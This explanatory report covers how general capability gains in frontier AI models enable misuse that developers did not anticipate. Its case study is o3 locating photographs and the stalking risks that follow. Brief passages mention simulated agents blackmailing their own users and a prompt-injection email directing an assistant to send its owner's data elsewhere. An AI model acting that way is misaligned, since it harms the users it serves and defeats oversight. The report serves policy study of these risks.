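# Unanticipated misuse arising from general capability gains in frontier AI models

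## What counts as unanticipated misuse of a frontier model?

Unanticipated misuse is the use of a model to harm other people in a way that the developer had not identified, or had not judged serious enough to test for, when it released the model. When a developer makes a general-purpose model better at reasoning, reading images, searching the web or writing code, the model also tends to get better at harmful tasks that draw on those skills, including some the developer had not thought of.

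Locating photographs is a simple case. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) describes asking o3, then a new model from OpenAI, to guess where he had taken a photo. He had taken it from an outdoor bar near his home in California, and it showed a bit of road, an anonymous house and some hills. After nearly seven minutes of cropping and zooming, o3 guessed a town about 200 miles away, with the correct area as its second guess. Willison later learned that o3 had access to his approximate location, but it also gave convincing answers for photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires. The same ability could help a traveller sort old holiday pictures or help a stalker work out where someone else's were taken.

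### Basic terms

When it was released, o3 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by ability, sets no threshold for computing power, and lets the boundary shift with a model's tools and permissions. Tools matter a good deal for misuse because an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as web search, can do things to a stranger that the same model could not do from memory.

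A general capability is an ability that is useful for many tasks. For example, the ability to read a blurred number plate can help with an insurance claim or with following someone home, so a developer who improves it makes the model more useful for both.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. Intent is separate from uplift, the usual word for how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who are given the model with people who have, say, only an internet connection. For photographs, the baseline would include image search and the patience of a skilled hobbyist, so a novice probably gains more from the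 model than an expert does.

A threat model describes who might do harm, to whom, by what steps and with what resources. The steps matter because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out, serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and an AI model may help with only some of them. The stalker, for example, still has to choose a victim, obtain a picture and travel. One ability can also be part of several threat models. A criminal gang and a government might both want an AI model that finds software flaws, but for different purposes.

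Developers limit harmful use with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, checking accounts and monitoring use. They describe their tests and safeguards in a system card, which they publish with the model. Many safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights) and run the model privately, so the developer cannot take the release back.

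### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

Developers fail to anticipate misuse for different reasons, and the difference affects what they could have done about it.

Sometimes nobody knows that the model has the ability being misused. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains how this can happen. A model's average performance over a broad range of text improves smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, but particular skills may not. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to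 predict than a season.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that language models accept any input, so a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. They tried the models as recommendation systems, a use researchers had rarely tested, and were surprised to find that larger models did better, despite having very little relevant data to learn from. Testing cannot guarantee that every such capability is found. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer for policymakers, illustrates why with the example of lying. A single lie in a hundred tests would prove that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers would not prove that it can't.

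In other cases the developer knows about an ability but overlooks a use for it. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, the model was already known to write fluent text, and the company had paid particular attention to influence operations, meaning organised political deception. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it went on to stop hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of abuses, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common. It did not specify which description applied to which use, so it may have anticipated medical spam but underestimated how common it would be.

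OpenAI also misjudged the form of a harm that it did foresee. It expected propagandists to generate long articles, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

A developer may also know about a use but dismiss it as too weak, rare or expensive to matter. Unmasking pseudonymous writers is a likely example, since human investigators could already do it slowly. The trade publication CyberScoop reported on a study by the doctoral student Daniel Paleka and several colleagues, in which language models did in minutes what might take a dedicated investigator hours. In one test, a model correctly identified 9 of 125 people from profiles that Anthropic had supplied. If each attempt takes minutes, an attacker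 can try thousands of people and keep the correct matches, provided that he can tell which are correct. A developer who looked only at the low success rate might reasonably dismiss the risk, and a test of whether a model can do the task at all would not show how much faster the task has become.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' plans for managing risk, says developers should look for both entirely new domains of risk and changes within domains they already watch, such as when a model that can take in much longer inputs becomes better at unfamiliar tasks. The review gave one developer a score of 7% for its efforts to identify unknown risks.

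### Unanticipated by whom?

Misuse is usually called unanticipated when the developer did not foresee it, because the developer decides what to test and when to release. In a draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to list threat models before training a new model, using evidence about similar models already in use. It also gave roles to people who can see things a developer cannot. Government agencies can study sensitive misuse in classified settings, whereas a company may have nobody who knows enough about chemical weapons to recognise a worrying answer. Academics develop ways to measure misuse, and members of the public can report it when it happens to them.

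So a use can surprise one of these groups and not another. Anyone who had run an email service in 2020 could probably have told OpenAI to expect medical spam. A developer may learn from internal tests what a model can do before any regulator hears of it. Users often know more than either because there are so many of them. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of its abilities. It is therefore very hard to establish that nobody anticipated a use. It is much easier to show that a particular developer had not tested for it by a particular date, though even that depends on how much the developer publishes.

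### Planned-for misuse and disobedient models

Most known misuse is not a surprise in any of these senses. By 2022, OpenAI had designed its detection systems partly to catch people who might use Codex, its programming model, to write malicious software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a ban on a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware campaigns. The attacks may have been serious, but OpenAI had expected this kind of misuse for years.

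Misuse through a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its trained refusals, also usually counts as anticipated. The safeguard failed, but the developer had already seen the danger when it trained the model to refuse the request.

Harm can also start with the model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates misuse by malicious people from mistakes and misalignment, where an agent takes erroneous or unintended actions, as in simulations where agents blackmailed their own users. Those cases are not misuse, because no person is using the model to harm someone. Prompt injection is a less clear case, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email that directs an AI assistant to send its owner's data elsewhere. The assistant acts against its user, but this counts as misuse because a person with bad intentions arranged it.

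### The 2023 argument for regulating frontier models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the now-familiar policy argument about such surprises in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. They argued that governments should oversee how companies build and release the most capable models. Most existing and proposed rules dealt with the settings where people use AI, such as law enforcement, and they gave three reasons why such rules would not be enough.

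*Frontier AI Regulation* describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. Part of its evidence is the kind of sudden jump in ability that Ganguli and colleagues had described, although the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute this evidence. The argument does not depend on such jumps, because nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform, and its abilities keep growing after release. Customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), programmers connect it to search engines and calculators, and users discover that asking it to reason step by step improves its answers. A developer's tests at release may therefore measure a weaker system than the one people are using a year later. Regulators also cannot watch only hospitals and power stations, because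 anyone with an account might misuse the model.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Some of that harm comes from models that do not behave as their developers intend, which is a separate subject from misuse. Misuse is hard to prevent partly because determined users keep finding ways around refusals, and partly because developers lack context about requests. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of altering a picture of someone, where the request can look the same whether it is for an art project with that person's consent or for disinformation without it. Better filters help with jailbreaks, but no filter can detect an intention that the user has not revealed, and a developer who blocks every suspicious request will also turn away many honest users.

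The proliferation problem concerns how fast abilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to use, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Models spread when developers publish them, competitors reproduce them or thieves steal them. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, in February 2019, and later that year investigators found fake social media accounts that used its pictures. Such examples are not necessarily typical, and some are benign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the release of model weights as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to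 remove.

These problems compound one another. A developer cannot design a specific safeguard against a use it has not thought of. It also cannot know that it should keep a model under its control until somebody discovers what the model can do, and by then the weights may be public. This is probably the paper's most durable point, since it holds whether abilities arrive suddenly or gradually.

Other parts of the paper are out of date. In 2023 it said that released models did not yet appear to have abilities that could severely threaten public safety. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices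 into law.

The paper drew some suspicion because employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped write a proposal for regulating their own industry. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called that suspicion healthy in a shorter summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a frontier model is also limited for anyone concerned with privacy, because it covers only models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were weapons, mass disinformation, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Using one photograph to find a former partner's new home falls far below that threshold, although the same reasoning about unknown abilities, imperfect safeguards and rapid spread applies. Later assessments have often kept the emphasis on large-scale harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the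 frontier of capability and dropped privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's opening examples of misuse include sexual images of real people made without their consent, which harm individuals, but they don't include locating someone or revealing someone's identity.

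## How does a general improvement turn into a particular harmful use, and can this be predicted?

A harmful use such as locating strangers can become practical because models gain better general skills, make fewer mistakes over long tasks, or become cheaper to use, or because people add tools and software after training. These changes usually happen together.

### Combining harmless skills

To locate Willison's photograph, o3 had to make out small details, know which plants and buildings belong to which regions, and weigh clues that pointed to different places. A model with web search could also look up a shop sign or compare its guess with other pictures. None of these skills is harmful in itself. A developer might improve image reading to help people scan receipts, improve search to help students, and test each skill separately.

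Suppose that to work out where a photograph was taken, a model must pick out the useful details, find the right web page and draw the right conclusion. If it succeeds at these steps 90%, 10% and 90% of the time (invented figures), and the steps fail independently, it succeeds overall about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the developer then improves only search, from 10% to 90%, the overall figure rises to about 73%. The people working on search would see a better search tool, and they might have no reason to try it on photographs of houses.

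A developer cannot work out how dangerous a combination of skills is from a model's scores on each skill, and has to test the whole task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task made up of two simple operations, looking up a number and adding it to a running total. The models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at the two together.

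### Reliability over many steps

Identifying a stranger or breaking into a computer network takes a series of steps, and one bad mistake can ruin the attempt. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to go right, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. For a 20-step task, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 12% to about 82%. An improvement of nine percentage points on a test of single steps would therefore take the model from usually failing at the whole task to usually succeeding.

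Sinha and colleagues rearranged this formula to find the longest task a model can complete with a given probability of success, s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The last column below shows it for s = 50%.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

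The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally hard, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later ones, so one mistake does seem to make others more likely. Planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

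Other measurements differ on how fast errors build up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33.0% predicted by compounding its success rate on short tasks. But the average for all ten models in the study fell only from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than compounding would predict.

METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, rates agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards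 of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot show whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, could produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments in which models did the same early steps less accurately when the whole task was longer. The 20-step calculation therefore helps explain why small gains matter, but it does not reliably predict a real agent's exact success rate.

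An attacker can also try more than once. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give him about a 73% chance of at least one success, though he would have to recognise it. In practice, he would probably gain less, because a model that fails at a task once will often fail at it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

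### When an attack starts to pay

An attack for profit makes sense when p × V is greater than C, where p is the probability of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of an attempt.

Here is an example with invented figures. A fraudster makes $50 from each pseudonymous account he links to a real name, and a model succeeds in 4% of attempts, so an attempt brings in $2 on average. He would lose money by hiring a human investigator for $200. An attempt with the model costs $8 in the first year, and the price halves every year. On average, he would lose $6 per attempt in the first year and $2 in the second, and break even in the third. In the fourth year an attempt costs $1, so he makes an average profit of $1 and has reason to make many attempts. If he tries 10,000 accounts, he spends $10,000, links 400 of them and collects $20,000.

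In this example, the model's success rate stayed the same and its price fell steadily, but the number of attacks could jump from almost none to as many as there are accounts to try. A higher success rate would have a similar effect. At 8%, the fraudster would break even a year earlier.

Real attackers face obstacles other than price. The fraudster has to tell the 400 correct matches from the wrong ones, and if that takes an hour of work per account, his profit disappears. The risk of arrest also does not halve every year. Attackers value success differently, too. Someone obsessed with a former partner may already be willing to spend weeks on a search, so a lower price changes little for him, although a more skilful model might change a lot. Lower prices probably matter most for the majority of people, who were never worth an investigator's time.

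Costs can also fall without a new model. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 language models on 16 standard tests of ability. Combinations of models and repeated answers often matched the accuracy of the best single model at a fraction of the cost. These savings depend on choosing the right model for each question, so an ordinary attacker would save less.

### Gains after training

After release, people keep improving a model through fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. Anderljung and colleagues compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools she has. Programmers can also build a model into a larger program that breaks a job into parts, or use one model to write and test prompts for another.

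Longer reasoning has made a large difference. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of their addition task when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons first, completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100. This reasoning costs money, so it can increase an attacker's expenses as well as the chance of success.

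Some techniques improve a model's performance only when the model is already capable enough. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected several examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but it helped much larger ones. A developer who tested either technique on a small model could reasonably have abandoned it without realizing that it would help a larger one.

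It is hard to judge a finished product's abilities by the size of its training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar amounts of computing differed widely in ability because of the work their developers did afterwards.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one property of a new model quite well. This is its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers call the relationship between loss and the size of the training run a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is:

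L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training smaller models. One of these, E, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Each tenfold increase in N shrinks the middle term by the same proportion, so the loss keeps falling, but by less each time. According to Wei and colleagues, curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

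Even these predictions require care. Lourie and colleagues could not detect the law in small models when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately, and small errors still grew when they extended the curve to larger models.

Loss can fall smoothly while performance on a single task jumps, as it did with GPT-3's addition, because any one task is a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues also describe a family of Google models whose success rate at writing computer programs rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion. The previous hundredfold increase in parameters had brought only very small gains.

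### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above that level. They showed eight graphs of this pattern across five families of models, for tasks that included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and a set of tests in 57 subjects.

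One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two different sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when researchers gave it one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed. Anyone who had relied on GPT-3's failure would have wrongly concluded that scaling could not solve the problem.

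Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. As in the 20-step task, the probabilities multiply, so the model's accuracy on single digits may have improved steadily while its score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

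They had several kinds of evidence for this:

- They took GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems and gave credit for being nearly right. The jumps turned into smooth curves.
- They kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions. The smaller models now scored a little above chance, and the earlier tests had been too short to detect it.
- They went through a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers simply right or wrong.
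- They produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, and they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models even while the scores stayed near chance. But they called this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied, in effect, that marking a choice right or wrong is also a harsh rule. When they instead measured the probability that Google's LaMDA models gave to the right option, the jumps they examined disappeared.

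Later work has found jumps even with gradual scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored answers to two large sets of exam questions this way, and performance still began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that luck also plays a part. Its experiments trained many small models to add, varying only the random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one good at longer sums and one bad, so a researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a jump or a smooth line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

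Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that all-or-nothing scoring explains most of the early examples of sudden jumps in ability, especially in arithmetic. But for misuse, all-or-nothing scoring is often realistic. A stalker who has four of the five digits of a house number will go to the wrong house. A jump that comes only from this kind of scoring can therefore still be a jump in harm. Their argument is useful because it suggests that gradual scoring might give warning of the jump, if somebody is already measuring the right task.

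### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was very noisy or improved suddenly. Small differences in method could also change the trend. On one set of common-sense questions, one research group's results showed a clean trend, while another's rose and fell.

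Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more successful. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computing used in training, without first predicting the loss. Their formula is −log Q = A/Cᵃ, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is computing, and A and a are constants that vary by benchmark. They tested it on 12 well-known benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as those used to fit the formula. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

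This is impressive, but the models had at most 17 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded results less than five points above guessing when they fitted the formula, because those results were too noisy. The method can therefore extend an existing trend, but it could not have predicted an ability that smaller models did not yet show.

For a familiar test and a moderate increase in scale, researchers can now often forecast a model's score to within a few points. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make such forecasts. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one benchmark were useful only if they drew on models whose training compute was within about a factor of 100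 of the target model's.

Forecasters can also try to predict a model's general capability instead of its score on a single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and extends the trend for three years, but notes that the trend may already have changed, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A single score also loses information. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that several factors predicted performance on an unseen benchmark better than one general index did with the statistical methods that fitted best, but that the general index did better with another type of method.

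Other forecasts concern rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will probably miss it, but a service with millions of users will produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added requests, and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests. Their misuse forecasts used requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that real users will ask the same kinds of thing as the testers, and that attackers will not change their approach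 when it fails.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead took real past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, some covering forbidden content that a user might want and others covering deception by the model itself. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's older test, which was built from difficult prompts. Where the two methods could be compared and the true rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

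The simulation predicted exact rates less well. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and overall it did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues add that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million.

### Why a smooth curve does not reveal new uses

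Each of these forecasts starts with a task or behaviour that somebody has named. Even a smooth curve for arithmetic does not show whether people will use the model to find their former partners. Ganguli and colleagues had to think of a harmful use before they could measure how well models performed it. Besides recommendations, they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people from a county in Florida. They thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it as a deliberately objectionable example.

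Suppose someone had thought of using models to locate photographs and had correctly forecast that the typical error would fall from 200 miles to 20 and then to 2. They would still need to know how small the error must be for a particular misuse. A burglar needs the right house, but a stalker who already knows which town his victim moved to may need only the neighbourhood. The accuracy required depends on what the attacker already knows, what else he could use and what he is willing to pay, and a forecast of the error includes none of these.

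Records of past use are of limited help, because people tend not to keep asking for things that a model does badly. If an older model was bad at working out where photographs were taken, its users would have left few such requests for a developer to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so their sample would probably not have included requests to locate an uploaded photograph.

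## Did anyone foresee that a chatbot would locate photographs?

OpenAI foresaw this at least in part. In 2023 it tested an earlier model's ability to locate photographs and described that ability as a privacy risk. The ability still surprised many people in April 2025, when ChatGPT users discovered how good its newest models were at it.

### The episode of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that both models could crop or transform an image, search the web and run code while reasoning about a question.

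Within a day or so, people were posting examples on X. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Models Are Surprisingly Good At Geoguessing* (2025), which excerpts a TechCrunch report, describes users giving o3 restaurant menus, street scenes, building fronts and selfies. They told it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken. In many cases o3 did not seem to rely on metadata, the information stored in a photo file that can include its coordinates. ForkLog's *ChatGPT Learns to Pinpoint Locations from Photos* (2025) quotes a user who had removed the location data first and still found the results "very freaky".

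TechCrunch pointed out that nothing stopped someone from screenshotting a stranger's Instagram story and using ChatGPT to try to doxx them, or expose private details such as their whereabouts. Its own tests gave mixed results. According to TechSpot, o3 correctly placed a picture of a purple rhino head in a speakeasy in Williamsburg, New York, while the older GPT-4o guessed a pub in the UK. But o3 also made wrong guesses and sometimes got stuck in a loop. The photography site PetaPixel ran a test the same week, reported in *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), and ChatGPT got five of eight photos right. It described a cemetery in Birmingham as probably being in northern England.

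OpenAI told TechCrunch in reply that visual reasoning would help with accessibility, research and finding places in an emergency. It said that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and that it was monitoring for abuse. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation* (2025) includes the full statement.

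These safeguards mostly concern who is in a picture, and a stalker usually knows that already. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made this point after she gave o3 a holiday photo showing only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly guessed the beach. PetaPixel noted in its account of her article that a stalker could get everything he needed from such a picture without asking for anything OpenAI described in its statement as private or sensitive.

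### From clue to location

Skilled human players tend to work from large areas to small ones. According to Georgia Tech, its master's student Casapu, a reigning GeoGuessr world champion, starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. He then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow down the region. He placed one road in Galicia, in northwestern Spain, because its signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in neighbouring Portugal.

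Language models can work in a similar way, starting from a clue that suggests a place and then looking for other evidence that fits or conflicts with it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes how this went wrong with a picture of a pub called the "Stags Head". Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, fixed on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 could not reconcile the clues and chose Melbourne. A stronger model, Mythos 5, used the rest of the picture to place the pub correctly in Cape Town.

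Those models had no tools. A model with tools can check its guess against information outside the photo. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025), researchers let models consult Google Street View and make five guesses, and the larger models typically got closer over successive guesses. Models can also check one kind of evidence against another. When Willison tried a picture with false GPS data, the answer suggested that the coordinates were fake or out of date.

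A model that doesn't check its first conclusion can go badly wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that xAI's model Grok mistook a photo of floods in Spain for one of Venice. Models often based their later reasoning on an early error like this, so a model that got the place wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

### What OpenAI tested

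The system card for o3 and o4-mini has a short section on photographs of people, which covers the risk that a model will identify the person and the risk that it will make an "ungrounded inference", such as guessing someone's job from their appearance. For both, OpenAI measured how often the models refused ordinary requests and adversarial ones designed to get around the refusals. When asked to identify people, o3 refused 100% of ordinary requests and 95% of adversarial ones, while o1, an earlier model, refused 77% of adversarial ones.

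The card contains no test of how precisely the models could locate a photograph, or of whether they would refuse to try. OpenAI had outside testers look for problems with images, and some of them may have tried to locate photographs, but the company reported only which model's answers they found safer. It put much more effort into the three dangers that its safety framework tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself). For example, it checked a filter for dangerous biology using the results of about a thousand hours of attempts to get unsafe answers.

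Location had received more attention a year and a half earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published shortly before the public could upload images to GPT-4, lists "geolocalization evaluations" under privacy. OpenAI ran the model on public sets of images, including one taken from GeoGuessr, to test whether it could, for example, name the city shown. The company warned that people could use this ability to find individuals "who do not wish their location to be known". It also noted a legitimate use, searching for an item or a place.

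OpenAI thought the danger was limited because GPT-4V usually could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city. It published no accuracy figures to support this. It trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, state sensitive traits such as race, or make ungrounded inferences, but its list of refusals did not include requests to locate photographs.

Outside researchers were already studying how chatbots disclose the location of photographs before this alarmed people in 2025. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where an image was taken, and labelled how precise the model's answer was at each turn. They tested whether another model could intervene when a conversation revealed too much. Existing models did this fairly well for countries and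 cities, but seemed to need extra training to recognise when an answer had named a restaurant or building.

OpenAI therefore knew of the ability and had identified this use, but decided that the model was too imprecise for it to matter much. That judgment was about GPT-4V in 2023, and OpenAI had qualified it by saying that someone's precise location would be hard to find "via the model alone". By April 2025 OpenAI had a better model, o3, which came with a search engine. OpenAI may have reconsidered the question privately, but it published no sign of having done so. Locating photographs with o3 counts as unanticipated misuse only in the narrow sense that OpenAI apparently did not think it serious enough to test for in that model.

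The original reassurance was also weaker than it sounds, because a woman could be in danger if her violent former partner learned only which city she had fled to.

### How accurate are the models?

Bellingcat, an investigative group that often works out where photos and videos were taken, has tested chatbots on the same task since 2023. That year it tried Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, giving them the city and date of each photo. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), neither gave even a halfway satisfactory answer without extensive prompting.

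In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's own travel photos and compared them with Google Lens, a search tool that finds similar images. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse. The best was o4-mini-high, a version of o4-mini.

Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models, as described in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It dropped five photos it had published in the meantime and scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail). Google's AI Mode, a version of its search engine built on Gemini, came first. The newly released GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers in the background,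 o4-mini-high had named the street, while GPT-5 Thinking gave the wrong country.

One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode identified the right town. Most older models got the country right, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro both chose France.

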